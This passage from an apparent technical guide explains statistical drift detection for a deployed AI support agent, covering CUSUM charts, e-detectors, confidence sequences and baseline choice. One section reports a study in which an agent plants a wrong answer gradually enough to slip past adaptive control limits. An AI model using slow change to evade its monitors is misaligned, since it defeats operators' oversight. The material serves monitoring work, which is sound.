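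The steps can also account for the difficulty of each session. Franck and colleagues build on a CUSUM that Steiner and colleagues designed in 2000 to monitor surgical outcomes while adjusting for how ill each patient was. Suppose the support agent's operator wants to detect a rise of about 70% in the odds of failure, from the earlier rates of 10% for routine questions and 40% for disputes. A failed routine question then adds 0.47 to the total, and a failed dispute adds 0.29. A passed routine question subtracts 0.07, and a passed dispute subtracts 0.25. With these steps, a night with many disputes no longer pushes the total up if the agent handles them as well as usual.

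This requires a reliable estimate of each session's chance of failure. Franck and colleagues' own chart tests whether such predictions still match the outcomes, and it needs only the predictions and outcomes, not the model's internals.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, sets out a limit on how fast any detector can be, which Gary Lorden proved in 1971. If a rule gives at most one false alarm every $\gamma$ observations on average, then for large $\gamma$ its worst-case detection delay is at least about

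$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence for a change that one observation provides after the change has happened. For pass/fail results,

$$D = f_1 \ln\frac{f_1}{f_0} + (1-f_1)\ln\frac{1-f_1}{1-f_0}$$

Lorden also showed that the CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, for any given false alarm rate, no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM.

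Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. For a drop from 80% to 70%, $D$ is 0.028 per session, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds $\ln 10 / 0.028 \approx 82$ sessions, or 13 hours. For a drop to 75%, it adds about two days. With fixed limits on single windows, making false alarms twelve times rarer added 38 hours to the delay for the larger drop, whereas with a CUSUM it would add about 14 hours.

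The formula is less reliable for forecasting the delay. With one false alarm every 15,000 sessions, it gives a delay of 341 sessions for detecting the 10-point drop, but a CUSUM needs only about 180. The bound holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, and at practical false-alarm rates the terms it leaves out can be large.

Moustakides's proof assumes that the operator knows the distribution of scores before and after the change, that observations are independent, and that the change is sudden and permanent. An operator rarely knows how bad the next fault will be. If scores drop by only 5 points, the total of the session-by-session CUSUM tuned for a 10-point drop has almost no upward trend, and the alarm takes about five and a half days. Newer rules called e-detectors need weaker assumptions about the distributions.

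The proof doesn't cover a gradual decline either, but a CUSUM with a fixed baseline still handles one fairly well. If the support agent loses one point a week, the window version should typically raise an alarm after about four weeks, whereas a fixed floor of 70% could take ten.

### When the assumptions fail

Correlation between scores does more harm to a CUSUM than to a limit on single windows. If the judge grades a little harshly for several days, each window still looks ordinary, but the CUSUM adds up the same error in every window. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.2 between neighboring windows, fading as windows get further apart, would make the standard CUSUM's false alarms about five times as frequent, while Shewhart's single-window limit would be almost unaffected.

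A regular daily cycle is less of a problem. If nights are harder than days, the total rises a little each night and falls again the next day.

Pass rates close to 100% cause a different problem, because failure counts are then too skewed for limits based on a normal distribution. An agent that passes 98% of its tasks averages one failure per window of 50 tasks, with a standard deviation of about one, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean is just under four failures. A healthy agent would exceed that limit once in 741 windows if its scores were normally distributed, but with actual counts it does so once in 56.

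A CUSUM designed for counts doesn't have to treat them as normally distributed. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes its use at Motorola, where engineers pulled on 16 wires at a time until they broke and counted the breaks at one weak point. The usual count averaged 1.88, and the engineers wanted to detect a rise to 3.2. An ordinary chart with a three-sigma limit would have given a false alarm every 79 samples on average and taken 9.5 samples to detect the rise. The CUSUM gave a false alarm every 109 samples and took 8.8 to detect the rise. On one machine's data, the CUSUM signaled at sample 10 and the ordinary chart at sample 14. The difference is larger for higher counts. When the usual count is 4, the CUSUM detects a rise to 6 in 9.7 samples instead of 23.5, with fewer false alarms.

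The textbook run lengths also assume that the operator knows the baseline and spread exactly. If the estimated spread is 10% too small, the standard two-sided CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 195 windows instead of every 465. In the simulations in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a typical preliminary study underestimated the spread by at least that much 10% of the time.

An error in the baseline is just as damaging. If the baseline is 1.4 points too high, the CUSUM treats a healthy agent as if its score had dropped by a quarter of a standard error. By Lucas and Saccucci's figures, it would then raise a false alarm about every 139 windows. A baseline from one week of 1,050 scored sessions has a standard error of 1.2 points, so an error this large would not be unusual.

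One remedy is to widen the limits to allow for the uncertainty, though this slows detection somewhat. In an example with 100 preliminary observations, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* raises the EWMA's multiplier from 2.938 to 3.384, which keeps the average run length above 465 in 90% of cases. An operator with several months of scores from a stable period can also replay them through the detector and count the alarms, which accounts for both correlation and odd distributions.

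These problems help explain why a method with an optimality proof did so badly on Mozilla's speed tests. The proof covers a single change from a known level, but the test data had changing levels and uneven noise.

### Looking back over a whole series

A CUSUM can work online, checking after each new score whether to raise an alarm. Retrospective segmentation, which includes MongoDB's method and binary segmentation, divides a finished series into stretches with different levels. According to iTeh's *Control charts*, the international standard for CUSUM charts covers both online monitoring and retrospective analysis.

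After all ten windows in the example, segmentation would split the series between windows 4 and 5, with an average of 10 failures before and 15 after. After window 6, only two scores would have come from the degraded agent, so segmentation could easily have put the split elsewhere or found none. It works best after an alarm, when the operator wants to match the start of the decline with a model update or an edit to the instructions. If the operator runs it after every new score, it becomes an online alarm, and its false alarm rate has to account for all those repeated tests.

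Bayesian online detection calculates the probability that the change has already happened. The operator has to state how often changes occur and what they look like. If $\rho$ is the chance that a change begins in any given window and $R_t$ is the likelihood ratio for window $t$, the odds of a change are

$$O_t = \frac{O_{t-1} + \rho}{1-\rho}\, R_t$$

Suppose the operator expects one change per 100 windows and assumes that a change lowers the pass rate to 70%. In the ten-window example, the probability that a change has occurred is 3% after window 5 and 21% after window 6. It falls to 19% after window 7, then rises to 74%, 92% and 99% over the last three windows. An alarm set at 90% goes off in window 9, the same window as the CUSUM alarm.

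Itkin explains that, if the assumptions are right, raising an alarm when this probability crosses a threshold minimizes the average delay for a given chance of a false alarm. A probability is also easier to act on than a CUSUM total of 17.0. But the probability depends on the operator's guess about how often agents break, and there may be little evidence for that guess. More general versions track a probability for every possible time since the last change and estimate the new level from the data, so the operator doesn't have to specify the size of the drop.

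### Catching invented text as it appears

Itkin applied these ideas within single answers, to detect the point where a language model starts making things up. The study used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. Of the 2,700 test answers, 943 contained at least one such passage. Several detectors used 33 measurements of each token, such as the probability the model had assigned to it, and Itkin set them all to one false alarm per 100 tokens.

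A CUSUM that got its steps from a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier tokens, raised the alarm after 11.5 tokens on average. A simple threshold on the network's output took 13.4 tokens, and logistic regression, which scored each token separately, took 30.8.

These delays count only the cases each detector caught. The CUSUM caught 24% and logistic regression 31%, so the faster detector may have been faster partly because it caught easier cases. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The false alarm rate was very high for practical use, since a typical answer had about 120 tokens. The invented passages averaged only about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm often comes as the passage is ending.

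Most of the improvement came from better scores for individual tokens. Replacing logistic regression with a more flexible model that still looked at one token at a time cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. A CUSUM based on a poor statistical model of the 33 measurements had a delay of about 41 tokens, longer than logistic regression without accumulation. This gives an agent's operator a reason to check the judge before refining the detector.

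*GeomHerd* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) used CUSUMs to detect when simulated traders start copying one another, and cited the figures of 44 windows and about 10 as a reason for choosing them. The more sensitive setting raised the alarm a median of 272 steps before herding set in. The main test used a simple mathematical market model, although the team also built a simulator with language models as traders.

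### A public tracker with 75 detectors

AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a public tracker that comes closer to the support agent's problem. It tests 25 models on coding every four hours and on reasoning and tool use once a day. Each model has a Page-Hinkley detector for each of the three sets of tests. The detectors run on daily medians and start after ten days of data.

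The tolerance, which corresponds to $K$, is 0.01, and the limit for coding and reasoning is 0.30. These values make sense if scores run from 0 to 1. With a fixed baseline, a lasting drop of 0.05 would then add 0.04 a day to the total and set off the alarm on the eighth day, ignoring noise. The tracker uses the running average as its baseline, however, so if the drop came after only ten days of data, the average would fall too and the alarm would take about 16 days.

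To catch sudden failures, the tracker also runs two tests every hour, comparing the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with the previous week. It raises an alarm for a statistically significant fall of at least 12 points. When the operators inserted 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50 into past data, the tests caught all of them, with a median delay of four hours. Because those falls were so large, the result is weak evidence of how well the tests would catch a fall of 15 points.

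On November 8, 2026, all 75 Page-Hinkley detectors were running and none had gone off. The models may have been stable, but the detectors could also have missed a recent 5-point decline, and they would never catch a decline of less than one point.

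## What happens when a score is checked again and again?

A 5% significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the operator runs it, so repeated checks make at least one false alarm more likely. Suppose the operator computes a 95% interval for the support agent's pass rate every day and raises an alarm whenever the interval excludes the usual 80%. If the agent never changes and days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ days is $1 - 0.95^k$.

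The chance of at least one false alarm still grows with repeated checks when each test covers all sessions since launch instead of only that day's. It grows more slowly, though, because successive totals share most of their data.

| Days checked | False alarm by then, each day tested alone | False alarm by then, running total tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
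| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

With unlimited checks, the last column would also reach 100%, because a healthy agent's running average will eventually stray from the true rate by more than any fixed number of standard errors. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates a chat assistant that invents facts in 28% of its conversations. The team wants an alarm if the rate passes 30%. Computing a new interval each week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, although the true rate stayed at 28%.

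Control charts such as the CUSUM account for repeated checks because they use the average run length, which is the expected number of checks before a false alarm. But that run length depends on assumptions about the scores. Other methods can guarantee a false alarm rate with fewer assumptions.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

These methods treat monitoring as gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each session's result comes in, bets that the session will fail. The odds are fair for an agent that fails 20% of the time, so no betting strategy can make money on average if the agent still fails at that rate. If the agent now fails more often, the bets tend to make money, so the bettor's wealth measures the evidence for a change.

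Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, write the wealth after session $t$ as

$$E_t = E_{t-1}(1 + \lambda_t r_t)$$

The return $r_t$ is the result minus its expected value if nothing has changed. If a failure counts as 1, a pass counts as 0, and the expected value is 0.2, the return is +0.8 for a failure and −0.2 for a pass. The bettor has to choose the bet size $\lambda_t$ before seeing the next result, but can base it on all earlier ones. The bet must be small enough that a single loss can't cause bankruptcy.

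A bet size of 0.625 suits a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 30%. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each pass by 0.875. A healthy agent fails 20% of the time, so its average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, which makes the bet fair. If the first five sessions are a failure, two passes and two more failures, the wealth goes from 1 to 1.50, 1.31, 1.15, 1.72 and 2.58.

A window of 50 sessions with the usual 10 failures cuts the wealth to 28% of its previous value, while a window with 15 failures multiplies it by 4.1. A healthy agent occasionally has windows with many failures, which keep the average at 1.

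Ville's inequality turns this into an alarm. If wealth starts at 1, never goes below zero and cannot grow on average, then

$$P(E_t \geq 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \leq \alpha$$

An alarm that goes off when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however often the operator checks. Three windows in a row with 15 failures each would bring the wealth to 68 and set off the alarm. If the betting starts just as the pass rate falls to 70%, the alarm goes off after about 110 sessions on average, or 18 hours.

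An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the "no change" claim is true. The bettor's wealth is an e-value no matter when the bettor stops.

This bet becomes much slower to detect a decline if the agent works well for a while first. The logarithm of the wealth moves by the same steps as the session-by-session CUSUM, but it has no floor at zero. After a healthy month, so little wealth would be left that the alarm would take about another month to catch a drop to 70%.

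### Intervals that stay valid

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. One way to build it is to bet against each possible pass rate separately. The interval at each look contains the rates against which the bettor has not yet reached a wealth of 20.

The intervals are wider than ordinary ones. A common version, tuned to be narrowest after 4,500 sessions, would estimate the support agent's pass rate to within about 18 points after one day, compared with 6.4 points for an ordinary 95% interval. After a month, the margins would be about 1.8 and 1.2 points.

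*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses sequential tests of this kind to monitor a deployed model's error rate. It argues that a warning system should ignore changes in the data that do little harm, so its tests raise an alarm only when errors rise significantly.

### A few human grades and many automated ones

Such a test needs correct grades, and people can grade only a few sessions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add automated grades without assuming that the judge is accurate. Their estimate of the failure rate is

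$$\hat R = \eta J_u + (H - \eta J_r)$$

$J_u$ is the judge's failure rate on unreviewed sessions. $H$ and $J_r$ are the failure rates that people and the judge give to the reviewed sessions. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the judge fails 20% of the unreviewed sessions. People review 20 other sessions and fail five, and the judge fails four of those five and no others. The estimate is then 20% + (25% − 20%) = 25%.

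The judge's bias cancels out on average, as long as the reviewed sessions are a random sample. A poor judge still adds noise, so Zhang and colleagues choose the weight $\eta$ from recent data, and a judge whose grades poorly predict human grades gets a weight near zero.

The alarm goes off when a lower bound on the average failure rate since launch exceeds an upper bound on the earlier rate by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance serves as the smallest drop in performance worth acting on. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

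In one test, the monitored model answered questions that became harder at step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 automated ones. The average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. Zhang and colleagues' alarm went off at about step 500, compared with 530 when using the true labels alone. The alarm came earlier with a better judge, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model. In a separate test on images, a method that used only automated labels never raised the alarm.

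The glide tutorial applies this method to its simulated assistant, with 100 judged conversations a week, 20 of which people also review. The method gave no false alarms in 50 weeks, at a setting that allowed a 30% chance of one.

In a second simulation, the share of conversations in which the assistant invents facts starts rising after week 15 and climbs from 28% to 63% over 30 weeks. The alarm goes off in week 38, when the share is about 55%. The weekly rate passes the 30% limit in week 18, but the monitor tests the average since launch, which doesn't pass 30% until week 25. Much of the delay comes from including the early weeks, when the rate was below the limit, and a different statistic could avoid this. glide presents the delay as the tradeoff for a trustworthy alarm.

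### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve the problem of the healthy past by starting a new bet at every possible change time. At each session the operator stakes another unit, and the detector adds up the wealth of all the bets so far. If they all use the same bet size, a single recursion gives the total:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

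Old bets may have lost nearly everything, but a bet that started just as the agent got worse has lost nothing.

If nothing has changed, an alarm at $M_t \geq 1/\alpha$ has an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$ sessions. This holds because the total wealth cannot on average exceed the amount staked, which is one unit per session. An alarm at 15,000 therefore requires an average of at least 15,000 sessions, or 100 days for the support agent.

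The guarantee holds even when the distribution of scores is unknown. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no game was decided by more than 80 points and that the team had been losing by at least one point on average. The e-detector, set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games, flagged an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

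The bet must still be fair at every session, given everything that has happened so far. Xie's warning about dependent sessions therefore also applies here, and a night with many disputes makes the bet unfair as well. As with the CUSUM that adjusts for difficulty, the operator can correct for known differences between sessions by using each session's own expected failure rate in the return $r_t$.

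### Rare false alarms or probably none

Every e-detector with a finite average run length will eventually give a false alarm, however long that average is. With some other alarm rules, a long average can also hide frequent early alarms, because occasional very long runs raise it. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that e-detectors rule out this pattern. With an alarm threshold of 15,000, for instance, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,500 sessions is at most 10%.

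An operator can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues explain that the bets must then share one unit of starting money among all possible change times, so later bets start with less. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives example weights for dividing this money. With those weights, a 5% limit for the support agent would mean a delay of roughly three and a half days in detecting a drop to 70% after a healthy month, and almost five days after a healthy year.

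That may be worthwhile if an alarm leads to expensive retraining. If false alarms take little effort to handle, the average run length is usually the better target, because the operator can restart the detector after each one.

### The price compared with a tuned CUSUM

A CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay when its assumptions hold, but there is usually no exact formula for its alarm limit. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, recommend finding the limit by simulation or from the guarantee that a limit of $b$ gives an average run length of at least $e^b$.

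The table gives approximate figures for a target of one false alarm per 15,000 sessions, assuming that sessions are independent, the 80% baseline is exact and the pass rate is 70% from the start.

| Rule | Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, limit from simulation | 5.7 | 100 days | 29 hours |
| E-detector | 15,000 | 115 days | 32 hours |
| CUSUM, guaranteed limit | 9.6 | 14 years | 50 hours |

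The e-detector's guarantee adds only about three hours to the detection delay here, while the same guarantee adds 21 hours for a CUSUM. Shin and colleagues therefore prefer the summed version when there is too little history to set a CUSUM's limit. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, a sum of this kind detected later changes faster than the CUSUM did, although its worst case was slower.

The comparison favors the e-detector in one respect, because its bet size was matched to the size of the drop. An operator who doesn't know how bad the next fault will be can split the stake between several bet sizes, and the average of the resulting e-detectors is still an e-detector. With ten sizes, this adds at most about 13 hours to the delay of the best size. Choosing the most successful size after seeing the scores would break the guarantee.

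An operator with months of stable scores can set a CUSUM's alarm threshold by replaying those scores, and gains little from an e-detector. The e-detector's false-alarm guarantee is more useful for a new agent or a score whose distribution is hard to model.

### Changes that nobody thought to score

The bettor can use all past data, so the detector can also learn what to look for. A pass rate may stay the same while an agent's answers become longer or start to omit something. Zhou and colleagues let the bettor train a classifier after each observation to tell recent texts from older ones, then bet that the next text will look like the recent ones.

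The bet is fair only if the operator knows how a normal text would score. Zhou and colleagues estimate this from a calibration set of texts from before the change. Their proof requires the set to become very large, but in simulations 30 texts were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target. Sets of 10 fell short only at the longest target, 10,000 observations.

Thirty sessions would still be a poor baseline for the support agent's pass rate. About a quarter of such samples would contain four or fewer failures, and with such a baseline a healthy agent would typically set off the e-detector above within about two days. Other samples would contain too many failures and make false alarms extremely rare, which would keep the average run length high.

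Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of real data. The share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. In bird photographs, yellow bills or white crowns became more common. The third set came from an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit. The supplier had updated its model on a known date, and the researchers compared the doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after.

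Delay was the average number of observations from the change to the alarm, or to the end of the data if no alarm came. Nearly all the adaptive monitors were faster than the fixed ones, which looked for a difference chosen in advance. The exception was yellow bills, where a fixed monitor given a description of the change was about as fast as two of the adaptive ones.

For the reviews, the fastest adaptive monitor used a language model to generate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. It was only slightly slower than a monitor given the true direction of the change. For the scribe, monitors that used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) did better because the update had changed the notes in many ways.

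The scribe's update was an improvement, since doctors had less unnecessary text to remove and many reported better-structured notes. An adaptive alarm like this one detects change in either direction, so someone has to judge whether the change is bad. The proposed questions help with that judgment, and the model calls for each scribe test of up to 250 notes cost a median of $13.59. As with any LLM judge, the model that answers the questions must stay the same.

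### Many scores at once

Most operators watch several scores, perhaps one for each language or type of request. If the support agent has 20 independent scores, each giving a false alarm about once every 100 days, the operator will get a false alarm about every five days.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of scores. With 20 scores, an e-detector's limit rises from 15,000 to 300,000. Because wealth grows exponentially after a drop, a fall to 70% takes only about 17 hours longer to detect.

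A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Subtracting this rate from one gives the expected alarm precision. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend controlling the false discovery rate for clinical systems that run many monitors at once.

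Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that a long average run length doesn't guarantee a low false discovery rate. If nothing ever changes, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate at the first alarm is 100%, even if that alarm takes 10,000 observations on average. They therefore limit the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. With a 5% error budget and a horizon of 400 observations, for example, the allowance is 0.05/400 per observation.

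Their rule ranks the $K$ scores by wealth and reports the top $r$ if each of them has reached

$$M \geq \frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowance per observation and $r$ is the largest number for which this holds. When five scores have strong evidence at once, each needs only a fifth of the wealth that a single score would need. The scores don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's scores usually come from the same sessions. Each bet must stay fair given what all the scores have shown.

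Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the rules on 100 simulated series, of which either 10 or 50 shifted by half a standard deviation. Each delay is the average number of observations from the change until a rule had flagged 80% of the changed series.

| Rule | Chance of any false alarm in 400 observations if nothing changes | Delay, 10 series changed | Delay, 50 series changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, no correction for the number of series | 97% | 61 | 68 |
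| Ranked rule | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |

Without a correction, a false alarm was almost certain. The ranked rule lengthened the delay by 24 observations when 10 series changed and by 9 when 50 changed. Bonferroni lengthened it by over 40 in both cases.

Controlling the false discovery rate at each fixed moment is not enough for an operator who acts on the first alarm. One method with that guarantee raised a false alarm in 91% of runs in which nothing had changed. A guarantee that also covers the first alarm is possible, but the rule must have some chance of never raising an alarm, and it needs more evidence to detect later changes.

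An operator who mainly wants to know that something has changed can combine all the scores into one alarm. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's comparison, combined alarms usually went off sooner than rules that had to identify which series had changed, especially when many had. The engineer who responds can then check the individual scores to find the cause.

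## What should today's score be compared with?

The support agent's normal pass rate of 80% must be measured over some period of past sessions. The operator can measure it once and freeze it, but then legitimate changes eventually set off alarms. The operator can instead recompute it every day from recent scores, but then a decline in the pass rate gradually lowers the baseline too.

### Frozen and moving baselines

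Suppose the shop adds a web page where customers can track their parcels. The easiest questions no longer reach the agent, so disputes rise from a third of its sessions to half. If the agent still passes 90% of routine questions and 60% of disputes, its pass rate falls from 80% to 75%. An alarm with a frozen baseline will count every later week as bad. AWS warns about this and recommends updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones.

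A frozen baseline can also be too low. If better instructions raise the pass rate to 86%, an alarm that still compares scores with 80% will not go off when the rate falls back to 80%.

A moving baseline adjusts to both changes, but it adjusts to faults as well. If the pass rate drops by $\delta$ points and stays there, the difference between the score and a $w$-day baseline shrinks to

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{d}{w}\right)$$

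after $d$ days. With a 30-day baseline, a 5-point drop looks like 2.5 points after 15 days and disappears after 30. From then on, the alarm is no more likely to go off than it was before the drop.

### Losing 0.1 points a day

A slow decline may never produce a large difference between today's score and a recent average. Suppose the support agent's true pass rate falls by 0.1 points a day, and the operator compares each day with the average of the previous 30. Once the decline has lasted 30 days, the expected difference stays at about 1.6 points for as long as the decline continues at that rate.

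| Day of the decline | True pass rate | 30-day baseline | Below the moving baseline | Below a frozen 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.0% | 79.85% | 0.85 points | 1 point |
| 30 | 77.0% | 78.55% | 1.55 | 3 |
| 100 | 70.0% | 71.55% | 1.55 | 10 |
| 200 | 60.0% | 61.55% | 1.55 | 20 |

If an agent's score falls by 0.1 points a day and the days in a rolling baseline are on average 15.5 days old, today's score settles at 1.55 points below the baseline, however far the agent falls. With 150 scored sessions a day, an alarm set at 2.3 standard errors goes off only when the difference reaches 7.6 points. It would go off about three times in the first 100 days, compared with once for an unchanged agent. With a frozen baseline, it would go off on three days out of four by day 100.

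If the operator graded all 1,500 sessions, the moving comparison would trigger an alarm on about one day in five. But it would still show a loss of only 1.55 points when the agent had lost 10, so the operator might well dismiss the alarm.

A CUSUM does better because it adds up the daily shortfalls. But the usual allowance of half a standard error, or 1.6 points, almost exactly cancels the 1.55-point shortfall, so the total reaches its limit only by chance, after roughly two months. With a frozen baseline, the CUSUM would take about one month.

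Another partial remedy is to leave a gap between the baseline and today. If the 30-day baseline ends 30 days ago, the shortfall settles at 4.55 points instead of 1.55. Disease surveillance uses a shorter gap. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* describes outbreak detectors that use a seven-day baseline but skip the two most recent days, which keeps the first cases of an outbreak from raising the baseline.

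### Agents that are supposed to change

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive limits on simulated groups of agents that learn from one another. In the main simulations, five agents built on GPT-4o-mini answered 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. Each agent started with some of the answers and had to ask the others for the rest. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, so a group had to keep changing to stay accurate.

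The monitor summarized the whole group's answers at each step as a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. The chart gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned if its limits were fixed during an early period, but few if they were recomputed from recent steps.

The researchers then made one agent give a planted wrong answer, which the others could adopt. The adaptive limits caught this when it began suddenly. When it began gradually, the limits shifted with the group's behavior and the chart raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly and ended lower than after the sudden change.

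Helm and colleagues prove that a harmful change can always be slow enough to escape adaptive limits, but the proof assumes independent scores with a stable distribution, which the simulated agents did not produce. A CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from recent data. Helm and colleagues also conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all genuine learning and catch every adversary, but nobody has proved this.

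The tradeoff is probably less severe for a pass rate. The charted number measured how the group's answers had changed, not whether they were correct, so learning and sabotage could look alike. Learning should raise the support agent's pass rate, and an alarm on declines ignores increases. Harmless and harmful changes are still hard to tell apart when a decline might have a harmless cause, such as a larger share of disputes.

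### A reference that was already declining

A baseline is also useless if the agent was getting worse while the operator measured it. Şenol ran into this problem in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (November 2026). Three fairly small or old models, including GPT-4o-mini, had to keep track of things like warehouse stock over 100-turn dialogues. In some dialogues the questions changed in difficulty partway through, and Şenol tested whether detectors could catch the change. Dialogues with constant difficulty were meant to be the stable reference, and Şenol looked for thresholds that gave a false alarm in at most 5% of them.

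Accuracy in the reference dialogues also fell, from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, as the conversation history grew. Even in dialogues where every question was easy, the models got only 10% to 14% right over turns 21 to 100. When each request contained a verified summary of the current state instead of the history, the models got 82% to 86% right.

Most detector setups that tracked accuracy had no threshold that met the 5% limit. Detectors that tracked other quality measures, such as the consistency of repeated answers, found at most 11% of the changes within 33 turns.

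No threshold could have solved this, because a threshold can separate normal scores from bad ones only if they differ, and accuracy collapsed in both sets of dialogues. An alarm lenient enough not to go off when the reference accuracy falls to 10% leaves almost no room for a real change to lower the score further.

In a separate replay of short math sessions, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes, even though the reference this time was stable by construction. Accuracy fell partway through, when the model began to see its own earlier replies, but the measured coherence and stability of its answers tended to rise. Making the alarm more sensitive to falling scores would therefore mainly have added false alarms.

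A single dialogue also contains little data. In Şenol's simulations, the smallest drop that detectors reliably caught in one 100-turn series was about 50 points. Averaging six dialogues lowered this to 20 points, and averaging 18 lowered it to 10.

A stable reference did help. In the dialogues with verified summaries, a CUSUM on accuracy whose baseline came from the first 30 turns caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes for each model. Şenol designed this test after seeing earlier results, and for one model the CUSUM also gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged dialogues.

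The support agent's operator should therefore look for a trend before freezing a baseline, for example by comparing the first and second halves of the baseline month. With 2,250 scored sessions in each half, this comparison reliably detects a difference of about 3 points, which is what a steady decline of 6 points over the month would produce. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* also recommends a representative period that covers busy and quiet times and seasonal patterns.

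### Finding out what moved the score

When the score falls, the operator needs to know whether the agent has changed and, if so, which part to fix. Each possible cause has its own check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of requests | Reweight scores by request type | The fall disappears at the old proportions |
| New or changed LLM judge | Rescore old sessions | The same sessions get different grades |
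| Changed instructions or tool | Run a frozen test set before and after | Results differ by more than between two runs of the old version |
| New model version | Consult the version log, then test both versions | The fall begins at the update, and the old version still does better |

More than one cause may be at work, so a positive result on one check is not a reason to skip the others.

### A different mix of requests

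To reweight the score, the operator calculates the pass rate $p_g$ for each type of request and combines the rates using each type's share $w_g$ in the baseline period:

$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_g w_g\, p_g$$

Suppose the support agent passes 72% of a week's 1,050 scored sessions, down from 80%. Half of the sessions were disputes instead of the usual third, and the agent passed 86% of the routine questions and 58% of the disputes. With the usual mix, its pass rate would have been ⅔ × 86% + ⅓ × 58% = 76.7%. The change in mix explains 4.7 points of the 8-point fall. The other 3.3 points are 2.7 standard errors, too many to attribute to chance.

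An overall rate can fall even when the rate for every group improves. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one data center's success rate rises from 40 out of 50 requests to 45 out of 50, and another's rises from 10 out of 20 to 55 out of 100. The overall rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7% because the weaker center now handles most requests.

*Lumos* (Pool, Beyrami and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft automated this check for Skype and Teams calls. When a metric gets worse, the software compares that day with the same weekday in the previous four weeks. It tests whether the mix of countries, devices and networks has changed, then matches calls from the two periods that are similar in these respects. If the difference is no longer significant among the matched calls, the software attributes it to the mix and raises no alert.

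Over four months, Lumos filtered out 89% to 98% of the alerts on five call metrics, including those caused by seasonal patterns or too little data, but still flagged all of the roughly 100 known incidents. This is good evidence that it rarely suppresses a fault large enough for people to notice, but it doesn't show that every suppressed alert was false. Pool and colleagues report that Lumos missed a faulty device that affected only a few calls.

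Reweighting works only if the request types are recorded correctly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that reweighting estimated a model's performance accurately when the population had really changed, but much less accurately when a data fault had made it look different. If the software that labels support requests starts marking disputes as routine, the adjusted score will be wrong. A new product line has no pass rate in the baseline period, so the operator has to report it separately, as *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) does for credit products that appear in only one period.

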